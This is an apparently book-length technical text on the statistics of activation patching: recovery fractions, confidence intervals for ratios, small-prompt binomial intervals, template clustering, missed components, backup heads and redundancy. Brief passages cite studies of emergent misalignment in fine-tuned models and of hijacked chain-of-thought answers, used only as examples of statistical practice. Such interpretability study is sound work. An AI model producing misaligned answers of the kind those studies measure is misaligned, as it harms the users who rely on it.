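The recovery fraction is the gain from the patch divided by the gap. In the introduction's example, patching one head raised the logit difference from −3.0 to −2.2. If the clean run scores 3.0, the gap is 6 logits and the head recovers 0.8/6, or 13%. Zhang and Nanda always divide logit differences by the gap, and *Whose Effect Is It?* describes the practice as standard.

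A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result, but recovery can fall outside this range. A negative value means the patch moved the output further from the clean answer. When *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) patched each of GPT-2 small's heads on 30 prompt pairs, a head in layer 10 had strongly negative recovery, in line with earlier work on the same task. Values above 1 occur when a patch overshoots, for example because it restores the components that help but not those that work against the answer. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) patched three layers of Pythia-1B together and reported a 95% interval for recovery of 84 to 112%, which is valid even though its upper end exceeds 100%.

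On a fixed set of prompts, the average gap is the same for every component. Dividing all the average effects by it therefore changes neither the ranking of the components nor the evidence that any effect differs from zero. A researcher can do all the testing in logits and convert to fractions at the end.

### Averaging ratios or dividing averages

With several prompts there are two ways to get a single recovery fraction, and they can disagree wildly:

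| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, in logits | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.1 | 3.025 |
| Gain, in logits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Recovery | 25% | 25% | 25% | 500% | 144% |

Averaging the four ratios gives 144%, but dividing the average gain by the average gap gives 29%. The second method weights each prompt's ratio by its gap, so the fourth prompt gets little weight because its gap is very small.

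The choice can also reverse a ranking. On these prompts, a component that gains 0.5 logits on prompt 4 and nothing elsewhere has an average ratio of 125%, while a component that gains 1 logit on each of the other three prompts has an average ratio of 19%. Dividing the averages instead gives 4% for the first component and 25% for the second.

Averaging ratios gives every prompt equal weight, which is reasonable if all the gaps are large. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) does this with gaps that average 10 to 13 logits. But Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, warns that if the denominators follow a normal distribution, a ratio has no expected value, because denominators can fall arbitrarily close to zero. In Franz's simulations, larger samples made the intervals from averaged ratios less accurate, because more data didn't remove the bias in the estimates. Trimming the most extreme ratios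 reduced the scatter but not the bias.

### Intervals when the gap may be near zero

Dividing averages is safer, but both averages are uncertain. Fieller's method, from 1940, handles this by testing possible values of the recovery one at a time. If $\rho$ is the true value, the average gain $\bar a$ minus $\rho$ times the average gap $\bar g$ should be zero apart from sampling error. The interval contains every $\rho$ for which

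$$|\bar a - \rho\,\bar g| \le t\,\sqrt{s_a^2 - 2\rho\, s_{ag} + \rho^2 s_g^2}$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_g$ are the standard errors of the two averages, $s_{ag}$ is their covariance, and $t$ is the usual critical value, 2.26 for ten prompts. This is the same as computing gain minus $\rho$ times gap on each prompt and running an ordinary t-test on the results.

The more common delta method approximates the ratio by a straight line near the estimate $\hat\rho = \bar a/\bar g$:

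$$\hat\rho \pm t\,|\hat\rho|\,\sqrt{\frac{s_a^2}{\bar a^2} + \frac{s_g^2}{\bar g^2} - \frac{2 s_{ag}}{\bar a\,\bar g}}$$

The next table compares them for ten prompts. The average gain is 0.9 logits, with a standard error of 0.3. The average gap has a standard error of 0.5, and gains and gaps are uncorrelated.

| Average gap | Recovery | Fieller, 95% | Delta method, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 15% | 4 to 27% | 3 to 27% |
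| 1.2 | 75% | 16 to 1,328% | −16 to 166% |
| 1.0 | 90% | Above 19% or below −663% | −32 to 212% |

The choice of method hardly matters when the gap is 6 logits. When the gap is 1.2, the delta method's interval badly understates how large the recovery could be, and it includes zero even though the gain is three standard errors above zero. In the last row, the gap is not significantly different from zero. Its true value could be tiny or even negative, so the ratio has no upper bound, and Fieller's interval splits into two unbounded pieces or, in still worse cases, contains every number.

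That already happens with the four prompts above. Their average gap is 3.1 standard errors from zero, just below the critical value of 3.18 for four prompts. The confidence set from Fieller's method includes every recovery above 21% and every recovery below −613%, so the estimate of 29% is nearly useless.

Franz cites a proof that any method that always returns a finite interval for a ratio can have arbitrarily poor coverage, so an unbounded interval is sometimes necessary. The standard bootstrap has this problem because it resamples the prompts, recomputes the ratio each time and reports the middle 95% of the results, which always gives a finite interval. When the gap is small, some resamples have a gap that is almost zero or has the wrong sign, and the ratios jump between huge positive and huge negative values. Franz recommends the delta method and the standard bootstrap only when the average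 denominator is at least three standard errors from zero. A special bootstrap that resamples Fieller's test statistic instead of the ratio doesn't have this restriction.

For delta-method intervals, the denominator's distance from zero in standard errors matters more than the number of prompts. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch, 2019) simulates a denominator with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1. Coverage came close to 95% only with more than 300,000 observations, when the mean was about 5.5 standard errors from zero. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) found the delta method comparable to Fieller's with 50 or fewer observations and recommends it for its simplicity, which is sound advice when the denominator is well away from zero.

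### Refusing to report a ratio

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* resamples the numerator and denominator together, on the same groups of prompts, and checks the denominator's interval first. If that interval contains zero, it reports no ratio and states that the reference is unusable. Otherwise it reports the ratio along with the denominator. This prevents a near-zero denominator from making a small change look like a large recovery.

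The ratios that pass this rule no longer have their stated coverage, a side effect Franz had pointed out for Fieller's intervals. Suppose the true average gap is two standard errors from zero. Its estimate passes about half the time, mostly when it is too large, and the estimates that pass are 39% too large on average. If errors in the gain are independent of errors in the gap, the reported recovery is then about a quarter too low on average. For gaps four or more standard errors from zero, nearly all estimates pass and the problem disappears.

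The rule also doesn't account for uncertainty in the numerator. In the study's main experiment, removing a subspace during training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and the interval for the reduction runs from 100% to 100%. The interval has no width because none of the 83 prompts produced a misaligned answer, so every resample also gives a rate of zero. A Wilson interval, explained below, would allow up to about 4% of similar prompts to produce misaligned answers, so the reduction could be as low as about 84%, which is still large.

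### Clipping values and dropping prompts

Some researchers set negative recoveries to 0 and recoveries above 1 to 1. If they do this prompt by prompt, it biases the average towards the middle. Suppose the gap is 1 logit on every prompt and a component's effect varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 1 logit:

| True average recovery | Average after clipping each prompt |
|---|---|
| −100% | 7% |
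| 0% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 68% |

A component that does nothing appears to restore a third of the behaviour, and one that strongly opposes the behaviour appears to help slightly. Using more prompts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. The bias shrinks as the gap grows, so it was smaller in the earlier example of Asiaee's clipping, where the gap was 6 logits.

Dropping prompts with small gaps avoids extreme ratios, but the result then describes recovery only on prompts where the corruption made a large difference. In the four-prompt example, leaving out prompt 4 gives 25% by either method, but this excludes the half logit that the component gained on that prompt.

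*SPACE* (2026), which tests how a video model's memory recovers from corruption, reports how much such a cutoff matters. With half of the memory corrupted, its method beat a baseline by 0.0150 on a recovery score across all cases. Excluding cases with small initial gaps changed the advantage to 0.0145, 0.0276 or 0.0322, depending on the cutoff. The method stayed ahead throughout, but its advantage more than doubled between cutoffs. Anyone who drops prompts should fix the cutoff before looking at the gains and also report results at several others, as this study did. Dividing averages usually makes dropping prompts unnecessary, since prompt 4 raises that estimate only from 25% to 29%.

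### Yes-or-no recovery

Another way to avoid tiny denominators is to count the prompts on which a patch restores the right answer. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) does this because dividing by small gaps produced enormous percentages. After each patch, it checks whether the model still ranks a text by the right author above one by another author. Random ranking would score 50%, so a score of 60% is only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect.

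Counting changed answers also introduces a threshold. If the logit difference is −3 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, a patch changes the preferred answer only if it recovers more than half the gap. Two heads that each recover 40% of the gap never change the answer when patched individually, but patching both always changes it if their effects are additive.

A count of $k$ successes on $n$ prompts is simple enough to allow good intervals even for small $n$. With $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval is

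$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, 95% interval contains every success rate for which a count of $k$ or more and a count of $k$ or fewer each have a probability of at least 2.5%. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior belief about the rate. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, the updated belief is a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k+1$, and the interval is its middle 95%.

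| Method | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | Coverage at a true rate of 90%, 8 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 65 to 110% | 100 to 100% | 56% |
| Wilson | 53 to 98% | 68 to 100% | 96% |
| Exact | 47 to 99.7% | 63 to 100% | 99.5% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 52 to 97% | 66 to 99.7% | 96% |

The normal approximation fails mainly because it gives a zero-width interval when a component scores 8 of 8, and a component with a 90% success rate does so in 43% of samples. The bootstrap also gives a zero-width interval in this case.

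Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same pattern in a larger comparison. They simulated 80,000 small language model evaluations, each with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also did poorly, and exact intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Their main simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because it draws the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When they tried mismatched priors, the Bayesian intervals still generally contained the true accuracy at least as often as the normal approximation's did.

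None of these intervals accounts for choosing the best component out of many. Among 1,000 components that each succeed on half of all prompts, about four will score 8 of 8, and the Wilson interval for each of those starts at 68%. An exact interval with a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 components runs from 27 to 100%, which is valid but so wide that it is almost useless. The sweep would need 15 prompts to make it unlikely that any of the 1,000 gets a perfect score. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) uses a better design. It ranks heads by the share of flipped answers they restore, then patches the top 8 or 16 together (seven in one model) and reports recovery on prompts not used in the ranking.

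### Recent results on 25 to 50 prompts

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) studied 25 prompts on which the language model Minerva-7B gave a false answer even though it appeared to have the right one available. Removing the direction for the false answer's token corrected 11 of the 25. Removing a random direction, an unrelated token's direction or the right answer's direction corrected none of them.

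*Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (2026) patched a model whose reasoning had been hijacked into a wrong answer. It chose the patch's layer and length on one set of maths problems and tested them on another.

| Result | Count | Wilson, 95% | Exact, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer's direction removed | 11 of 25 | 27 to 63% | 24 to 65% |
| Each control | 0 of 25 | 0 to 13% | 0 to 14% |
| Patch on new problems | 10 of 30 | 19 to 51% | 17 to 53% |
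| Same, larger test | 13 of 50 | 16 to 40% | 15 to 40% |
| Patch in the comparison with other methods | 18 of 30 | 42 to 75% | 41 to 77% |
| Rewording the prompt instead | 15 of 30 | 33 to 67% | 31 to 69% |

The first result is convincing despite the wide interval. The ablation did better than a given control on all 11 prompts where the two differed, which would have a two-sided probability of about 0.001 if both were equally likely to do better. It is less certain that the ablation improves the answers overall, because it improved 11 and made three worse, which gives a p-value of about 0.06.

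The patch for hijacked reasoning recovers some answers on new problems, but the data can't distinguish a rate of one in five from one in three. The evidence that patching beats rewording is much weaker. Both methods ran on the same 30 problems, and patching solved three more than rewording. Even if rewording solved no problem that patching missed, the p-value for that difference would be 0.25.

Continuous recovery on few prompts is also sensitive to its denominator, the clean run's output minus the corrupted run's, which can be negative on some prompts. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, swept the attention heads of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 maths problems. In their clean run the model writes out its reasoning, and in the corrupted run it answers at once. The output measure is the right answer's logit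 minus the highest logit of any other token. Reasoning may not raise this margin on every problem. If the margin is 2.0 without reasoning and 1.5 with it, a patch that raises it by 0.25 has a recovery of −50%. A few such problems among 32 could dominate an average of ratios, but they would have little effect on a ratio of averages if reasoning raises the margin overall.

### Prompts from the same template

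All the intervals so far treat prompts as independent. Prompts that fill the same template with different names share its wording, length and the positions of important tokens, so a component that works well on one is likely to work well on the others. Ten variants of one template therefore provide less information than ten unrelated prompts.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the loss for a small maths model on problems generated from templates. Every row below uses 100 problems:

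| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score, in points | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage when resampling by template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary intervals stayed equally wide throughout while the true spread more than tripled. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the approximate number of independent prompts to which $n$ prompts are equivalent, if each template has $m$ variants:

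$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

In this formula $\rho$ is the correlation between two prompts from the same template. Qiu estimated it at 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Adding more variants of each template soon stops helping, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed the number of templates divided by $\rho$. For the 15 templates that Wang and colleagues used, the limit would be about 20 independent prompts if $\rho$ were 0.74 and 150 if it were 0.1. Qiu's figures describe accuracy, and the correlation for patching effects could be quite different. The correlation also varies a lot between datasets. Qiu found a median of only 0.034 for programming tasks grouped by the software project they came from.

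To resample by template:

1. Draw as many templates as the study has, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Include all the prompts of each template drawn, as many times as it was drawn.
3. Divide the average gain by the average gap.
4. Repeat about 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

These intervals are still too narrow with ten templates, as the last row of Qiu's results shows. Another option is to average the gains and gaps within each template and apply Fieller's method to those averages, using the number of templates as the sample size. If all the prompts come from one template, they can't be used to estimate how much the effect would vary across other templates.

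Repeated answers to one prompt cause the same problem. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 26.9% of 670 generated answers to 52 distinct prompts were misaligned. A Wilson interval based on the 670 answers would run from 24 to 30%. The individual judgements needed to resample by prompt were no longer available, so the paper based its interval on the 52 prompts and reported 17 to 40%.

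A held-out prompt isn't really new if it is a variant of a template used to choose the components. Qiu first split the templates into two sets separately within each difficulty level, and found that most of the original questions behind one set also appeared in the other at a different level. Splitting by question instead barely changed the main estimates, but a researcher can't know this without checking.

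### Floor and ceiling effects

A recovery fraction needs a behaviour that is clearly present in the clean run and clearly absent in the corrupted one. If the model can't do the task, or the corruption hardly affects it, the gap between the runs is small and the fraction is unstable. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026), for example, measured how much of the improvement from fine-tuning an image model survives when only some of the changed weights are kept. The original model was already so accurate on a dataset of pets that fine-tuning had little left to improve (a ceiling effect), so the paper replaced that dataset with one of satellite images.

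Choosing prompts where an effect is large enough to measure limits the conclusion to similar prompts. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, 2026) asked where a model stores its confidence in an answer it has just given. They replaced the answer's representation with an average, which made the reported confidence collapse, and then restored the original representation at one position in one layer. They used only answers in which the model had been highly confident, because low confidence has little room to fall. Their patching results therefore describe how the model expresses high confidence, and low confidence might work differently.

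In the same experiment, restoring the last position of the prompt in a late layer recovered nearly all the confidence. This follows from the network's structure, since the model computes its next token directly from that position. Kumaran and colleagues point this out and rely instead on the order of the effects. Restoring the position just after the answer worked best at layer 25, while restoring the last position became effective only after layer 30.

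Yes-or-no measures have the most severe floor effect in a sweep over single components. Suppose the example sweep starts from a logit difference of −3, so a neuron has to add more than 3 logits to change the preferred answer. One of the five real neurons, with an average effect of 0.5, would change the answer on an average of 0.6 prompts out of 100, and a neuron with no effect would change it on 0.1. Nearly all of the 10,000 neurons would score zero, including most of the real ones, even though the same runs measured in logits would put each real neuron about five standard errors above zero.

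## Components that a sweep misses

A sweep can miss a component that matters to a behaviour. The sweep may have used too few prompts to separate the component's effect from noise. The researcher may have estimated the effects with attribution patching, which is badly wrong for some components. Or the component may be redundant, so disabling it changes little because another component does the same job. More prompts solve the first problem and exact patching solves the second, but redundancy can hide a component even when the researcher knows its individual effect exactly.

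### Too few prompts

A neuron in the example sweep with a true effect of 0.3 logits lies three standard errors above zero. To pass the Bonferroni threshold of 4.57, its estimate has to be at least 1.57 standard errors too high. The probability of that is

$$1 - \Phi(4.57 - 3) \approx 0.058$$

so the sweep misses the neuron 94% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other effects.

| True effect, in logits | Passes with 100 prompts | Passes with 400 prompts | Prompts needed for an 80% chance |
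|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 2,920 |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 28% | 730 |
| 0.3 | 6% | 92% | 325 |
| 0.4 | 28% | over 99% | 183 |
| 0.5 | 67% | over 99% | 117 |

If the network had 100 neurons with an effect of 0.3, the sweep would list about six of them. A researcher who took that list as complete would overlook the other 94 or so.

Running the whole sweep on 400 prompts would take four times as many patched runs, but only plausible candidates need the extra prompts. Suppose the researcher keeps the 200 neurons with the largest absolute estimates and tests them on 400 new prompts, correcting for 200 tests. A neuron with an effect of 0.3 is among those 200 about 75% of the time and almost always passes the second test. Its chance of discovery rises from 6% to about 74%, with 8% more patched runs. This procedure doesn't help much with a neuron that acts only on rare prompts, because its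 average effect is usually too small to place it among the 200.

### Two failures of attribution patching

Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which attribution patching gives an estimate near zero for a component with a large effect.

A sweep that uses a linear approximation can miss heads whose attention is saturated. A head divides its attention among tokens with a softmax, which is nearly flat when one token gets almost all of it. Suppose the log-odds of attending to a token are 6, so it gets 99.8% of the attention, and patching lowers the log-odds by 8. The token's share falls to 12%, a drop of 88 percentage points. The linear estimate is a drop of only 2 points, because the slope at the starting point is 0.0025. Recomputing the attention weights exactly, and using the linear approximation only for the rest of the network, fixes this. Doing so for all heads together takes less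 compute than two forward passes.

The other is cancellation, where a component raises the right answer's score directly but also causes later layers to lower it. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. If the approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect breaks the cancellation.

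The cancellation explanation was checked on the three neurons in Pythia-12B whose estimates the correction improved most on a prompt about cities and countries. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect effects. The correction helps less over many prompts, because the same neuron's effects seldom cancel on all of them.

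False positives are a smaller problem than false negatives because the researcher can patch the top-ranked components exactly and discard those that don't matter. Finding false negatives this way would require patching every component exactly, which attribution patching was meant to avoid.

### A bound on missed effects

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues proposed a way to limit how large a missed effect could be without patching every component:

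1. Set aside the components that attribution patching ranks highest, 1,024 in their experiments, and patch those individually.
2. Draw a random subset of the remaining components, including each with a small probability $p$ (they tried 1% and 3%). Patch the whole subset at once and record the effect. Repeat many times.
3. For each component, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of those with it. The difference $d$ estimates its own effect.
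4. Choose a threshold $\theta$ and take as the null hypothesis that the component's effect is at least $\theta$ in absolute value. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\theta - |d|}{\mathrm{SE}(d)}$$

5. Take the largest p-value among all the remaining components. This is the p-value for the hypothesis that at least one of them has an effect of $\theta$ or more.
6. Find the smallest $\theta$ for which that p-value is below the chosen level, such as 5%.

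To rule out large effects among the components a sweep missed, the researcher tests each one against the null hypothesis that its effect is large, whereas most tests in a sweep use a null hypothesis of no effect. This needs no Bonferroni correction because every component must pass before the researcher can conclude that none has a large effect, so testing more components makes a false conclusion less likely.

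Patching 100 components together tests all of them in one run, but the other 99 add noise to the estimate for each. In the example sweep, where every neuron's effect varies independently across prompts, this noise almost exactly cancels the benefit, so patching random subsets is no better than running the same number of single patches. Patching subsets saves many runs when most components have no effect on any prompt.

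The bound assumes that effects are additive and that the subset averages are close to normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues found the distributions acceptable on inspection, but suggest a bootstrap as a safer alternative. The normality assumption is weakest in the most important case, when the sweep has missed a component with a very large effect, because that component would skew the distribution.

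If components interact in pairs, the expected value of $d$ is the component's own effect plus $p$ times the sum of its interactions. Suppose two neurons back each other up, so that patching either one alone has no effect but patching both changes the output by 1 logit. With $p$ at 3%, the expected estimate for each neuron is 0.03. With enough runs, the method would certify that each effect is below 0.1, which is true of each neuron alone but does not limit the effect of patching both. Exact patching has the same problem, and later studies have concentrated on it.

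### AND and OR

In Heimersheim and Nanda's example from the introduction, a component C has two inputs, A and B. C needs both inputs in an AND circuit but only one in an OR circuit. Suppose C adds 4 to the right answer's logit when it has the inputs it needs. The table shows how much the output changes when a researcher patches A alone or both A and B. Patching B alone gives the same result as patching A alone.

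| Circuit | Clean A into corrupted run | Clean A and B into corrupted run | Corrupted A into clean run | Corrupted A and B into clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | +4 | −4 | −4 |
| OR | +4 | +4 | 0 | −4 |

Sweeps that restore or corrupt one component at a time therefore both find C, but the restoring sweep misses A and B in the AND circuit, and the corrupting sweep misses them in the OR circuit.

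Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose running both sweeps and comparing them. Connections found only by corrupting the clean run belong to AND gates, those found only by restoring the corrupted run belong to OR gates, and those found by both add their effects. The two sweeps need comparable cutoffs, since otherwise an additive connection can pass only one of them and be mistaken for part of a gate. They also show that gradient methods applied to the clean run miss OR connections entirely, because the output is flat with respect to A while B is working. A greedy search does better, because once it has removed A, removing B breaks the circuit.

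Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an exact formula for the difference between the two directions. Let $R$ be the output gained by restoring a component in the corrupted run and $D$ the output lost by corrupting it in the clean run. Then

$$D = R + J, \qquad J = L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{restored}} - L_{\text{damaged}} + L_{\text{corrupted}}$$

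where $L_{\text{restored}}$ and $L_{\text{damaged}}$ are the outputs of the two patched runs. The interaction $J$ measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. In the table, it is 4 for A in the AND circuit and −4 in the OR circuit.

Interactions can be as large as the effects themselves. On 1,000 prompt pairs, restoring head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting it in the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. Four backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th by restoration but between 15th and 128th by corruption. Restoration can also miss heads that corruption finds. Nine heads that detect or track the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 by corruption, but between 19th and 139th by restoration.

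### Backup heads and counterweights

Self-repair occurs when the rest of a network compensates for a disabled component. The best-studied case is the recipient task in GPT-2 small, where three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, and the average logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those eight at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backups were producing part of the behaviour.

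Gong and colleagues prove that no score measured one component at a time in the intact model can reliably identify such backups, because a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that does nothing. Their method therefore measures each head's effect in the intact model and again with the three name movers removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a backup above another head with probability 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ordinary single-head ablation and 0.665 for attribution patching with the correction for cancellation.

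The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the eight backups by their direct effects after removing the name movers. But the method depended on removing the right heads. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the probability fell to about 0.40. The method also has to start from a known set of important components, and it agreed only weakly with measured repair on other mechanisms, where the average rank correlation was 0.12.

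The eight documented backups don't all behave alike. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four most similar to name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Head 2 in layer 10 fits the usual description of a backup better, since its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed. Head 2 in layer 11 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 with the name movers active to raising it by 0.24 without them.

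*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that some components constantly work against others, and that much of what looks like repair is one side being released when the other is removed, rather than a response to damage. The test used four models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect. The researchers weakened and then reversed those neurons' signal in steps, and measured the contributions of 81 neurons and other directions downstream.

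As the signal weakens, the contribution of a component that switches on only once the signal is weak enough should stay flat and then rise, whereas that of a component that constantly opposes the signal should follow a straight line. Of the 81 components, 68 had a contribution with a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights, meaning their contribution rose as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three strengths explained 65 to 91% of the variation at two strengths in between. This is good evidence for a gradual response, but as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, another smooth curve might fit as well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the recipient task also followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

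A counterweight's effect in the intact model determines whether a sweep can find it. If it clearly opposes the behaviour, it appears in the negative tail of the distribution, so a researcher who keeps only positive effects will miss it. If its opposition to one component happens to balance its own support for the answer, its total effect is near zero and it looks like an irrelevant component.

Backups can also hide most of a network's dependence on a group of components. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) studies small transformers trained to sort numbers, and identifies a set of heads with large gradients but small individual effects. Removing one of these heads lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing the whole set lowered it by 43.8. The models had about 3.5 such heads each, so the individual losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint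 loss is roughly four times that. Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict because Ye divides by the loss from one head instead of the sum.

### Overlapping effects in Geneformer

After the sweep over single features in Geneformer, Kendiukhov removed features in combination. For 20 pairs from an earlier study, the joint effect was typically 0.74 times the sum of the separate effects. For seven triplets of features related to the same biological process, the ratio averaged 0.59, and for one mixed triplet it was 0.56. Of 5,000 effects on later features, 94.1% were smaller than the sum and 0.14% were larger.

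The triplets show no redundancy beyond what the pairs already imply, although Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy deepens as more features are removed. Some of the fall in the ratio from 0.74 for pairs to 0.59 for triplets is automatic, because a triplet contains three overlapping pairs. If each feature has an effect of 1, a ratio of 0.74 means each pair loses 0.52 to overlap. Three such losses would leave a triplet with 1.44 of a possible 3, a ratio of 0.48, which is lower than the observed 0.59.

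This redundancy also differs from backup. When two components back each other up, removing both does more damage than the separate effects suggest, as in the OR circuit. In an AND circuit, removing either input does all the damage, so the joint effect is half the sum of the separate effects. AND gates therefore produce ratios below 1 under ablation, although Kendiukhov takes the results as evidence that the model has no AND gates. The near absence of ratios above 1 is evidence against backups among the features tested, but with so few combinations, it is weak evidence about the other 4,000.

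### Removing components together

The obvious way to find backups is to test every pair, but 10,000 components form

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999}{2} \approx 50 \text{ million}$$

pairs. With 100 prompts each, that takes 5 billion patched runs, compared with a million for the example sweep. The Bonferroni threshold rises from 4.57 to 6.1 standard errors. There are also about 167 billion triplets, and a behaviour with three copies of a component can survive the loss of any two. Testing pairs is realistic for small numbers of components. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form only 10,296 pairs, about as many tests as the example sweep.

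Group ablation removes many components at once, then splits the groups whose removal changes the behaviour into smaller ones. It can detect two components that back each other up only if both are in the same group. If a researcher divides 10,000 neurons into 100 random groups, two particular neurons end up together only 1% of the time. Removing a random half of the neurons catches both a quarter of the time, but may also destroy the behaviour for other reasons. Grouping by layer or suspected function gives better odds if the two backups share that layer or function.

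The effect of removing a group of components also depends on which other components remain. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the 118 heads outside GPT-2 small's recipient circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been removed.

Greedy selection removes the component with the largest effect, sweeps the remaining components, and repeats. Choosing ten neurons this way takes about ten sweeps, or 10 million runs. The method can find a backup component after removing the one it backs up, but if removing either one alone has no effect, the method selects neither.

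*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain et al., 2026) compared greedy selection with single-head screening in five models that had to copy a domain name or IP address from the prompt. Of the 20 heads that screening chose, greedy selection also chose only 3 to 5, although removing either set did similar damage. Redundancy among heads could explain the small overlap, but so could differences between the methods. Screening excluded heads that mattered as much for other questions, and greedy selection stopped at ten heads. Greedy selection also considered only the 30 heads with the largest individual effects, so it could not have found a backup head that has no effect until other heads are removed.

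A component's Shapley value is the average effect of removing it over all the orders in which a researcher could remove the components. In the OR circuit, removing A has no effect if B is still there and a 4-logit effect if B is already gone. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so A and B each have a Shapley value of 2 logits. They have the same values in the AND circuit, so Shapley values reveal both kinds of component but don't distinguish them. Each of eight interchangeable backups would get only an eighth of the effect, which could be too small to detect.

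Gong and colleagues mention Neuron Shapley as an alternative to conditioning on a known set. It estimates each neuron's average effect when neurons are removed in random orders. Each order requires about 10,000 runs per prompt, and in most of those runs thousands of neurons are already missing. An effect measured under those conditions may have little to do with how the intact network works.

### An empty tail

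Suppose a sweep of 10,000 neurons on 100 prompts finds none above the threshold. The reasoning behind the 2024 bound also applies to exact patching, so we can conclude at the 5% level that every neuron's average effect is below the largest absolute estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. If no neuron has an effect, the largest absolute estimate is usually about 0.40 logits, so the sweep rules out average effects above about 0.57 logits. With 1,600 prompts, this limit falls to about 0.14 logits.

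The limit applies only to neurons patched one at a time, in one direction, on prompts of that kind, so the behaviour may still depend on the neurons. If effects add up, 60 neurons with an effect of 0.1 logits each could restore an entire gap of 6 logits, yet in 99% of sweeps with 100 prompts none of them would pass. The tail could also be empty in a sweep that corrupts the clean run if two neurons produce the whole behaviour but each can compensate for the loss of the other.

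Patching larger groups can distinguish these cases. If the effect is the sum of many small ones, restoring a random half of the neurons should close about half the gap. If it comes from a pair of backups, restoring either one should close the whole gap. If corrupting all 10,000 neurons together leaves the clean answer intact, the behaviour probably doesn't depend on them, unless their positive and negative effects cancel.

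## Whether the same components appear when the analysis changes

If a researcher repeated the example sweep on 100 new prompts, sampling error would change the list of significant neurons somewhat. The list could also change on the same prompts if the researcher measured log-probability instead of logit difference. Using more prompts reduces sampling error, but it doesn't remove differences caused by the choice of analysis. If zeroing a neuron lowers the logit difference by 0.5 on average and replacing its activation with the mean lowers it by 0.2, more prompts would only make the estimate of that 0.3 difference more precise.

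The choice of threshold works the same way, since it changes how many components are selected. Templates are in between, since the variation they cause shrinks only if the researcher adds new ones. Changing the random seed used to pick prompts produces ordinary sampling error, while changing the seed used to train a sparse autoencoder produces a different set of features.

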